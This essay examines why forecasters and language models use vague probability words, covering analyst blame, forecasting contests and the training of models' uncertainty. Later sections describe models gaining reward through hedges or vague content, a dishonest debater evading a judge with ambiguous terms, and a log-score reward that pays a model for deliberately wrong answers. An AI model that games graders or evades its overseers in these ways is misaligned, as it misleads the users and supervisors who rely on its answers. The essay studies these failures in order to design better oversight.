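### Blamed for misses, then for false alarms

Tetlock and Mellers argued in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that even honest analysts might learn to be vague if the people judging them were unfair enough. They described American intelligence as the ball in a game of "accountability ping-pong". Critics accused the agencies of failing to connect the dots after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and of connecting too many after Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

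An agency can respond to such criticism without getting any better at its job, by changing how much evidence it requires before it issues a warning. Suppose that, with its present skill, an agency can catch 80 percent of coming coups if it accepts false alarms about 40 percent of stable countries. If it requires stronger evidence, it might raise false alarms about only 15 percent of them, but catch only half the coups. The agency requires less evidence after a missed coup and more after a run of false alarms, so critics always have a new mistake to attack.

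Hindsight makes this worse. People who know an outcome exaggerate how predictable it was, and they judge a decision more by its result than by the reasoning behind it. The critics can also reverse themselves on policy. After 2001 they argued that agencies should exchange more information, and they faulted the CIA for staying out of a shared government network. After a soldier copied thousands of documents from that network for WikiLeaks in 2010, the CIA's decision looked wise.

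Tetlock and Mellers expected agencies in this position to protect themselves by obscuring their records, because it is better "to reduce than to increase the targets for the second-guessers". A forecast of 20 or 80 percent is easier to second-guess than "cannot rule out".

The argument is plausible, but it predicts how organisations behave from research on other institutions, and Tetlock and Mellers did not measure whether estimates became vaguer after a scandal. The agencies' official vocabulary became more precise after the Iraq failure, but Congress had required some of that change, so it may show only that outside pressure can make estimates either vaguer or more precise. Analysts could also still avoid precision by writing "moderate confidence", and many did.

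### How critics read a vague estimate

Vagueness protects an analyst only if critics give her the benefit of the doubt. They might instead interpret a vague estimate in the way that makes it look worst.

Friedman argues in *War and Chance* that analysts who leave their estimates vague often let critics make their judgments look worse than they were. He combined survey experiments with a review of famous intelligence failures, and concluded that the usual view of uncertainty and blame may have things "exactly backward". Robert Kennedy, for example, later described the 1962 estimate on Cuba as far more definite than its wording. A figure such as 20 percent, if that was what the analysts believed, would have been harder to misquote.

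A CIA officer who reviewed the book describes the historical finding more mildly, writing that Friedman shows analysts are blamed as often for failing to deal seriously with uncertainty as for being too specific. If so, analysts have little to gain or lose from vagueness on average.

Famous failures are also a biased sample, because they are the cases in which somebody did get blamed. If a vague phrase had fully protected the people who used it, the episode would never have become famous. The review can therefore show that vague wording sometimes fails to protect people, but not how often it succeeds. Experiments are better suited to measuring that, because researchers can show two groups the same outcome and change only the wording.

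### "Unlikely" against "20 percent"

Several such experiments have measured how much people trust a forecaster after learning the outcome. Jenkins, Harris and Lark showed people forecasts that turned out to be on the wrong side of 50 percent. When an event happened, a forecaster who had given it a "20 percent" chance kept more credibility than one who had called it "unlikely". A range, "10 to 30 percent", preserved credibility as well as a single figure did, so the benefit did not come from sounding exact. Before people learned the outcome, the wording made no significant difference to credibility.

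The psychologist David Mandel took this as evidence against the idea that vague words shield intelligence agencies from blame. Collins and Mandel (2019) tested the idea more widely in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, noting that the earlier work had looked only at forecasts that went wrong. They asked people to imagine consulting a financial adviser who either called a large rise in a stock's price "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a percentage. The participants then learned that acting on the forecast had made them richer or poorer. They rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser again.

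The first experiment had 258 participants and the second had 601. The table gives effects in standard deviations of the credibility ratings; 0.8 is usually considered large.

| Forecast of a rise | What happened | Who kept more credibility | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20–25 percent | It rose | Adviser who used numbers | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| "Unlikely", or 20–25 percent | It fell | Adviser who used words | 0.80 | 0.46 |
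| "Likely", or 70–75 percent | Either | No clear difference | – | – |

Collins and Mandel explain the pattern by what people take the wording to recommend. "Unlikely" draws attention to the stock not rising, so people hear it as advice not to buy, which is good advice if the stock falls and bad advice if it rises. "A 20 percent chance" is more ambiguous because it implies that the stock probably won't rise but also draws attention to the possibility that it will. The adviser therefore gets less credit when the stock falls and less blame when it rises. "Likely" and "70 percent" both suggest buying, so people judge the adviser the same way with either wording.

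Collins and Mandel's second experiment supports this. Once they controlled for how clearly the forecast seemed to recommend something and whether that recommendation worked out, the forecast's numerical accuracy no longer predicted the adviser's credibility. People were judging the adviser on advice that was only implied. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts give forecasts in numbers and, separately, advice in reasoned argument.

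On these results, an adviser who wants to be trusted, and who cares equally about every client, would do better to say "unlikely" than to give a number. If forecasts of 20 percent are well calibrated, the event happens one time in five, so numbers help once for every four times they hurt. Using the effect sizes from the first experiment, the average effect of choosing numbers is about 0.2 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.80, or −0.45. For forecasts of 25 percent in the second experiment, it is about −0.15.

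An adviser who mainly fears disasters would do better with numbers. For numbers to be the better choice, a miss would have to matter more than three times as much as a success on the first experiment's figures, and nearly twice as much on the second's. Those ratios seem realistic for an intelligence analyst, because few people remember the coups that an agency correctly called unlikely.

The investments were imaginary, though, and each participant judged only one forecast. "Unlikely" is also a fairly committal word, though less so than one might expect, since people in the second experiment thought it meant 48 percent, on average. Neither experiment included "may", "might" or "cannot rule out", the phrases that analysts would presumably use to avoid commitment. The studies show that a clear verbal forecast can hurt its author more than a numeric one, but they don't show whether a noncommittal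 forecast would hurt less than either.

### When "may" is the safer choice

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a coup in the fictional country of Norland this year. She can write either "30 percent" or "a coup may occur", and we measure the blame she gets in points.

If she writes "30 percent" and there is a coup, critics will complain that she predicted there wouldn't be one, and she gets 8 points of blame. If there is no coup, a few people will grumble about the warning, and she gets 1 point. If she writes "may", the blame depends on her readers. After a coup, friendly readers treat the word as a fair warning, while hostile readers say she dismissed the risk. If there is no coup, friendly readers soon forget the warning, and hostile readers call it scaremongering.

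In the right half of the table, the analyst now has a long scored record, in which about 30 percent of her "30 percent" forecasts have come true. Showing this record to her critics halves the blame she gets after a coup. Her agency also adds 2 points of blame for every forecast it can't score.

| | No record: coup | No record: no coup | Expected blame | Scored record: coup | Scored record: no coup | Expected blame |
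|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 percent" | 8 | 1 | 3.1 | 4 | 1 | 1.9 |
| "May", friendly readers | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 5 | 3 | 3.6 |
| "May", hostile readers | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 11 | 6 | 7.5 |

Without a record, writing "may" is safer for an analyst if her readers are friendly but more dangerous if they are hostile. If she doesn't know which kind she will get, "may" is the safer choice only if she thinks the chance of friendly readers is above about 62 percent. Tetlock and Mellers disagree with Friedman on roughly this point. They expect a vague estimate to be harder for critics to attack, while he expects critics to fill in the meaning themselves. Both can be right about different audiences, since vagueness may protect a columnist with loyal readers but not an agency facing a hostile committee.

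With both the record and the penalty, "30 percent" is the better choice whoever is reading. Both changes are needed. If the agency keeps a record but doesn't penalize unscorable forecasts, "30 percent" has an expected blame of 1.9, while "may" still has only 1.6 among friendly readers. Any penalty above 0.3 points makes "30 percent" the better choice for them too. Analysts might therefore keep writing "may" under a scoring scheme that ignores the forecasts it can't score.

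The analyst might also be tempted to misstate her probability. If her superiors are still angry about the last missed coup, she could write "60 percent" when she believes the chance is lower, to avoid looking complacent. A Brier score discourages this over the long run because it penalizes misreporting.

None of this helps an analyst whose forecasts are poor. If half of the events she calls 30 percent likely happen, her record is no defence, and she would still get 8 points after a coup. With friendly readers, she would go back to writing "may" unless the penalty was more than 1.5 points. Weak forecasters therefore have the most reason to resist scoring, though good ones may resist too if they don't know how good they are.

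The record also has to be long to show that an analyst is well calibrated. Among ten forecasts of 30 percent, a perfectly calibrated analyst could easily see anything from one event to five. Among 100 unrelated forecasts, the number should usually fall between 21 and 39. Friedman warns that this kind of check is hard to do in national security. An analyst who made one such forecast a month would need more than eight years to reach 100. The Canadian analysts produced about 100 scored forecasts each, but those were spread over several years and nine levels of probability. Most analysts would have to rely on an overall score or their unit's pooled record, which would be less useful for defending a single bad call.

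## Probability words in language models, 2022–2026

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from human text, and they express doubt in the same loose words people use. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers on how models put their uncertainty into words or numbers, the earliest from 2022. Most of the papers had models give a number, and only about a fifth looked at hedges that were a natural part of a sentence, the form chatbot users usually see.

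### What "unlikely" means to a model

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven words and phrases described, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model gave ten whole-number answers from 0 to 100 for each word or phrase, and the researchers compared the averages with those from 20 older studies of people.

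The models ranked the words in the same order as people, and they placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly at 0, 50 and 100 percent. They gave most of the other words higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent among people. The averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, a difference of some five points per word. The gap may be wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was only about two points, and Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive.

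The average gap of five percentage points between models and people is small compared with the 60-point range in how Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted "serious possibility". If a chatbot tells a patient that side effects are "unlikely", the patient's own interpretation of the word will usually matter more than that average gap.

This assumes that a model uses "unlikely" for the same probabilities it gives when asked about the word. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving a model a number and asking for a word, then giving it the word in a separate query and asking for a number. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Answering "50" every time would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that.

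These tests used the words alone, but a surrounding sentence can change the result. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others, who found that models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement the model treated as true. People do this too, but less. David Mandel had found a similar bias in people who inferred probabilities from intelligence reports. Anyone who used a language model to put numbers on old verbal estimates would have to check that the numbers reflected the original wording and not how likely the model rated the events themselves.

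### How reliable a "likely" answer is

A model can define "likely" correctly and still attach it to wrong answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore studied how models use such words. They had models answer questions using uncertainty words, then fitted a score to each word so that the scores best predicted which answers were right. For comparison, they drew on psychology studies for people's interpretations of 115 phrases.

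The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a set of science questions:

| Phrase | People's reading | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Duan and colleagues present the fitted scores as probabilities, but the scores don't show that GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely". They run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and every score in between is a multiple of 1/31, which suggests that they are ranks or have been rescaled. Some words may also have appeared in only a few answers, since the researchers fitted the scores to 300 questions from each set. It is safer to conclude that "likely" and "very likely" accompanied GPT-4o's least reliable answers, and that answers with a plain "I think" were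 more reliable.

The human meanings worked better on some subjects than on others. On the science questions, they separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones better than two standard statistical measures did. On school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the right one had the more confident wording only about 41 percent of the time. The fitted scores raised this to about 60 percent, so the wording contained some information about accuracy, but a reader using the ordinary meanings would have been misled.

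### Asking the same question twenty times

A confidently worded wrong answer can be an honest mistake, but wording that hides how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next is a different fault. Researchers can check for it by asking the model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier replies, which is impossible with a human analyst.

Suppose a model names Jones as the director of a film, and researchers then ask it again 20 times. If 17 of the new answers are compatible with Jones and three name somebody else, they put the model's confidence in Jones at 17 out of 20, or 0.85. (This is closer to likelihood than to what intelligence agencies call analytic confidence.) Next they rate how certain the original wording sounds, using people's usual readings of the words. "It was Jones" rates 1, and "it was possibly Jones" perhaps 0.5. The faithfulness of the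 answer is then

faithfulness = 1 − |how certain the wording sounds − the model's confidence|

The plain answer scores 0.85 and the hedged one 0.65, so here the hedge makes the answer less faithful.

To score a whole model, researchers sort its answers into ten groups by confidence and average the groups' faithfulness scores. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, and the groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model whose wording always matches its confidence gets 1.

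In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 by this measure on a set of hard factual questions. Telling the models to express their uncertainty raised the scores only slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.59.

Eikema and colleagues then trained the models on their own answers. They sampled ten answers to each training question and worked out the confidence of each from the other nine. They had another model write a matching phrase into the answer, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, and trained the original model on the results. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, improved its score from 0.52 to 0.78 and lost between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on three sets of questions.

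In more than half of its replies to the hard questions, the trained model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". This can look odd, since a person in that position would say "I don't know". But the model was right on only about 22 percent of these questions, so the phrases at least warn the reader that the answer is probably wrong.

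Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that produced a number instead of a phrase, and it scored 0.81, barely better than the version that used phrases. With either version, the method can't detect a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, since the model's confidence will be high and confident wording will count as faithful.

A model could also use probability words in its own way but consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9, readers could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. For each model, they calculated its average confidence when it used a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase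 again.

Within one set of questions, Liu and Cohan's predictions for GPT-5 were off by 0.11 on average. When they applied each phrase's average confidence to a different set, the error grew to 0.26. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence hardly varied from phrase to phrase, so a reader would gain little by telling the phrases apart.

Most models ranked their phrases in roughly the same order across sets of questions. Much of that agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, a large open model, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So readers can learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

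### What the graders reward

After a chatbot has learned from text, developers usually train it further. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to score well with it. Often a language model compares the answers instead. The chatbot will learn to hedge or to sound sure, depending on which the graders prefer.

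The older evidence suggests that reward models favor answers that sound sure. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Zhou and others found in 2024 that reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave negative scores to statements with hedges. A 2025 study by Leng and others also found that a reward model favored high certainty. Ulmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the human raters had marked uncertainty down. That is plausible, because a rater who can't check an answer has little to judge it by except how it sounds. But the evidence about raters is indirect, since a reward model can acquire preferences that its raters didn't have.

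Some AI judges also appear to penalize tentative wording. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested language models as graders of job interviews. A small Llama model gave a 1 to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively", and a larger one gave a 2 to similar answers. These examples are weak evidence, because the models marked the answers down as general or lacking in detail, and a human interviewer might have done the same.

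More recent judges have rewarded hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 model answers to questions about pictures. They changed phrases like "there is a dog" to "there appears to be a dog" and added stock openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", but kept the claims about the pictures the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the altered answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher than the originals, which had averaged between 2.1 and 2.4.

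The researchers added the hedges and the openings together, so either could have caused the rise. It may also have been fair to give a little credit for hedging, since the judges had found invented content in more than half of the original answers. But Liang and colleagues also examined a large collection of answers that AI judges had already compared in pairs, and the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After they trained a model on those preferences, it hedged 2.3 times as often as before. Longer answers have room for more hedges, which may explain part of both figures.

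Graders can also reward vague content that contains no hedges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of answers to 100 mostly technical questions. One answer in each pair made a few specific claims, and the other made many general ones. On exercise, for example, a specific answer might explain how it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one would say that it "supports health". Three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, and both the reward models and the AI judges chose the vague answer more often than people did.

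Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove false, an advantage vague pundits also have. But all four of their reward models were trained on the same set of comparisons, so the result may reflect a flaw in that set.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the graders used different criteria. Suppose one grader checks the facts. It gives a plain claim 2 points if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and gives the same claim with "appears to be" added 1.5 points if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60 percent of the time will average 1.2 points with plain claims and 1.3 with hedged ones. Hedging raises the average score whenever the model is right less than two-thirds of the time. Another grader can't check the facts and gives 1.5 points to anything that sounds sure and 1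 to anything that doesn't, so hedging always lowers the score. Liang's judges were checking for invented details and were more like the first grader, while a person comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject is more like the second.

### Hedging without a motive

An analyst might write "may" to avoid a reprimand, but a language model has no career to protect. If its answer seems evasive, that can only reflect a pattern that training rewarded, whatever the reason. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that even explicit statements of confidence in a model's output may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge.

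Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while having them play different roles, and the way the models expressed uncertainty varied widely. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. How well the wording matched the correctness of the answers also varied greatly by role.

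The model's vague wording before a monarch more likely reproduced the way people write such scenes than came from fear, as a citizen's might. Experiments on whether vague wording protects forecasters from blame therefore can't explain why a model hedges, but they may still apply to the people who train models, who have something to lose when a chatbot is plainly wrong.

### Forecasts in numbers

Models in forecasting contests must give probabilities, so any hedging shows up in the numbers. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a system that looked up information before forecasting the answers to questions from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that it came close to the human crowd's calibration. But Halawi and colleagues observed that its forecasts were pulled away from 0 and 100 percent.

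*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports similar caution. On events that went on to happen, most models gave lower probabilities than a prediction market did, even though they could see the market's prices. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100 percent, even when the market price implied near certainty. This comparison covers only events that happened, so it can't distinguish a pull toward the middle from a general lean toward "no". A pull toward the middle would also make the models' probabilities too high for events that didn't happen, so checking those events would settle the question.

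Other models erred in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and that most did worse than someone who always gave the overall frequency of "yes" as the forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which also used 300 Kalshi questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering "50 percent" every time.

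Forecasting systems improved quickly in 2026. ForecastBench, a continuing contest, compares AI systems with Tetlock's superforecasters. In July its organizers' report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

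The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with a "frozen human baseline". The company has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

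A contest on Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer in the same season. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026), which is far too little to rule out luck. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system in 2026.

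The best results mostly come from systems built for forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. He also lists, among the remaining challenges, forecasting what would follow if some other event happened.

Results like these would be hard to achieve if the systems kept their forecasts much too close to 50 percent. Suppose a system has good reason to think an event 95 percent likely but always reports 75 percent in such cases. Its expected Brier score on those questions would be 0.0875 instead of 0.0475, which is much worse than the score of forecasters who are willing to say 95. The systems could still be slightly too cautious, because a system that is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones can tie despite some unnecessary caution. Researchers would have to check the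 systems' calibration to know whether they are.

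## Keeping AI supervision from rewarding noncommittal answers, 2018–2026

Unlike the organizers of a forecasting contest, people who train or grade a language model often can't wait for the outcome, because the question may be about the year 2100, a disputed legal ruling or a research plan that nobody has tried. The model may also be better at the task than the people checking it.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed that supervisors who can't tell whether an answer is right can still find errors by checking whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent. A chess engine failed one check by giving opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 failed another by forecasting that a sports record would improve and later get worse, though a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after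 the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

But consistency checks only find contradictions, and a model can avoid most of those with answers that have nothing in them.

### Passing the checks without any information

Suppose a supervisor asks two models about the invented country of Norland. Event A is that the government signs a pension agreement next year, and event B is that the central bank cuts interest rates. The first model answers "50 percent" to every question. The second gives A and B a 50 percent chance each and treats them as independent.

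| Check | Always "50 percent" | Two coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 100 | 50 + 50, passes | 50 + 50, passes |
| "A and B" is no likelier than A | 50 and 50, passes | 25 and 50, passes |
| "A or B" equals A plus B minus "A and B" | 50 = 50 + 50 − 50, passes | 75 = 50 + 50 − 25, passes |
| "A and B" equals A times "B, if A happens" | 50 against 25, fails | 25 = 50% of 50, passes |

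The first model does surprisingly well for one that never changes its answer. A simpler way to catch it is to ask for the probabilities of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, such as the prime minister's party finishing first, second, or below second in an election. The model gives each outcome a 50 percent chance, so its answers add up to 150 percent. Somebody could sell it a 50-cent ticket on each outcome, pay out a dollar on the winning ticket, and be sure of a 50-cent profit.

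Further questions about A and B won't expose the second model's flaw, because all its answers come from a single consistent set of probabilities. It would give the same answers about any two events in any country, so its answers contain no information about Norland. To discover this, the supervisor has to compare the answers with some outcomes, or with a better forecaster's answers, rather than with each other.

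*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a way to measure how bad a contradiction is. It treats a model's probabilities as prices in an automated market, where each bet moves the price, and works out the largest profit a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If the model gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, that profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √(*b*(1 − *a*)))

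The model fails the check if the result is 0.01 or more. Answers of 60 and 50 percent barely fail. The three answers of 50 percent about the election give 0.17 by the same calculation.

The measure is stricter near 0 and 100 percent. Answers of 46 and 46 percent and answers of 2 and 90 percent both add up to eight points short of 100, but the first pair passes with a score of 0.006 and the second fails with 0.033. This is reasonable, because a 10 percent risk is five times as large as a 2 percent risk. But a supervisor who trained a model to pass the check would also push it slightly towards the middle of the scale, where noncommittal answers are.

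### Human remedies and their AI counterparts

Agencies and tournaments have tried six remedies for vague forecasts. The table gives the nearest AI counterpart of each.

| Remedy for people | Nearest AI counterpart | Stops working when | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined question | Questioning copies of a model about what its terms mean | The argument is too long for anyone to find the flaw | Experiments with people playing the AI systems |
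| Number | Scoring the model's stated confidence | Nobody can mark the answer, or the model gives right and wrong answers the same few numbers | AI experiments |
| Deadline | Asking about events that happen soon after the training data end | The outcome comes too late, or has leaked into the data | Analogy, except for forecasts |
| Independent judge | Having a separate model forecast from the text | The text sways the reading model but doesn't inform people | AI experiments |
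| Long record | Scoring thousands of the model's answers | The model or the type of question changes | AI experiments on new types of question; otherwise analogy |
| Consequences | Charging for answers that nobody can score | Declining to answer costs more than being wrong | Analogy and arithmetic |

### Cross-examining a debater

Defining a question in advance stops a pundit from deciding afterwards what "crisis" meant. The closest counterpart in AI grew out of a training method called debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a judge who couldn't solve a problem alone can still recognize a flaw once one side points it out.

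Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in 2019, with people playing the AI systems, and published their findings in 2020. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The other had to defend a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

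Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with a new one. The team then made the debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim in each round, but the dishonest side could still use ambiguous words to evade scrutiny.

For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four. The debater says that three of them lie "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent attacks the first half, or 5 and 7 if the opponent attacks the second. Either list looks fine by itself, but together they count 5 twice.

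The team's solution was cross-examination. The opponent may question a copy of the debater that hasn't been told which half is under attack, and ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If 5 is excluded, the second half contains only one prime. If 5 is included, the opponent asks whether "between 0 and 5" also includes it. If it doesn't, the first half contains only two primes, and if it does, the halves overlap. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

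A debater might also refuse to commit, for instance by objecting to how the claim is framed. That is allowed, but the debater then can't use the claim to advance the argument, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. Noncommittal answers in general could probably be handled the same way, by letting a model decline to take a position but not giving it credit for one.

Copies can also agree without committing to much. If they all answered "yes" to everything, they would never contradict each other, just as the model that always answers "50 percent" never fails the check on A and not-A. The opponent can respond by wording a question so that "yes" damages the debater's own case. It is harder to fix the opposite problem, where honest copies may disagree on a sufficiently obscure question, which would make an honest debater look evasive.

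The team thought cross-examination helped in practice, but it didn't stop a debater from making an argument so long that neither side fully understood it. The honest debater might be fairly sure the argument was wrong but unable to find the mistake. Researchers have since sketched a debate protocol meant to avoid this problem, but it works only if small changes in the starting probabilities don't change the conclusion much.

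Nobody can copy a human debater, so the players had to simulate the rule in good faith by going back and replaying the debate when someone changed an answer. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people evade questions, but weaker evidence about what a model would do after thousands of rounds of training to win.

### Brier scores as a training reward

Developers usually train models to reason by giving them problems with known answers, and rewarding a right answer with 1 point and a wrong one with 0. The reward is the same whether the model adds "I'm certain" or "this is a guess", so nothing in it discourages bluffing. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that this kind of training makes calibration worse. They had models state a numerical confidence after each answer, and subtracted a Brier score from the reward:

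reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term penalizes the model for misstating the chance. The first term grows with *p*, so the model still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

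| Chance that the answer is right | Model states that chance | Model always states 50 percent | Model always states 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 60 percent | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 percent | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.80 |

A fixed answer of "50 percent" loses almost no reward on questions that really are close to even, but it loses a lot on easy and hopeless ones. On a hopeless question, a model that gives itself a 10 percent chance of being right receives a reward of about zero, so the reward doesn't encourage it to bluff.

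Not every proper scoring rule would work here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic score is dangerous because its penalties have no upper limit. Suppose the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. A model whose best answer has an even chance of being right can expect 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. If it instead gives an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, it gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. A model trained this way could be perfectly calibrated on hard questions without ever trying to answer them. The Brier version avoids the problem because the expected reward for the best answer, *p*², is never negative.

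Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration. They also proved that it, like any similar reward built on a bounded proper scoring rule, favors models that are both accurate and well calibrated. But proving which models would score best doesn't guarantee that training will produce one, and later work suggests that it often doesn't.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even models trained with this reward mostly state only a handful of different confidence values, and give the same ones to right and wrong answers. Like the forecaster in Brier's example who said "30 percent" every day, a model that wrote "80 percent" after every answer could be calibrated, but its stated confidence wouldn't help readers tell which answers were more likely to be right.

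Part of the explanation may be that models start with a narrow range of confidence levels, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues. A model that almost always writes "95 percent" will rarely write "40 percent" on a hard problem during training, so the reward has few chances to reinforce the better number. The paper proposes an earlier round of training on example solutions. The model learns confidence levels from both right and wrong solutions but learns reasoning only from right ones, so it can learn to express low confidence without learning the mistakes.

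Other researchers have changed where the number comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* doesn't have the model write the number as text, and it had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and programming problems. That is encouraging, but answers to those problems can be marked, and none of these rewards works on a question with no answer key.

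### Deadlines, readers and records

Deadlines keep human forecasters from claiming they were right but early. With an AI forecaster, supervisors can choose events that take place after its training data end but before they need to grade it, as contests such as ForecastBench already do. This doesn't work for a forecast about 2100, and scoring the model on how well it predicts other forecasters' answers would only teach it to agree with them. For answers that aren't forecasts, such as legal advice, the closest equivalent might be to have the model commit to an answer before it sees how the user reacts, though this is only an analogy.

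One model can easily serve as an independent judge of another, but AI judges have sometimes rewarded hedges and sometimes penalized tentative wording. Band and colleagues (2024) gave the judge a narrower task in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Their model writes a passage, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the model's reward depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

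Suppose a model is asked who directed a film, and its best guess, Jones, has an 80 percent chance of being right. If it writes "about 80 percent likely to be Jones", a reader who believes it has an expected Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). If it writes only "Jones", the expected score is 0.20. If it writes "several names have been linked to the film", and that leaves the reader at 50 percent for Jones, the expected score is 0.25, the worst of the three, even though this is the only answer that can't turn out to be false.

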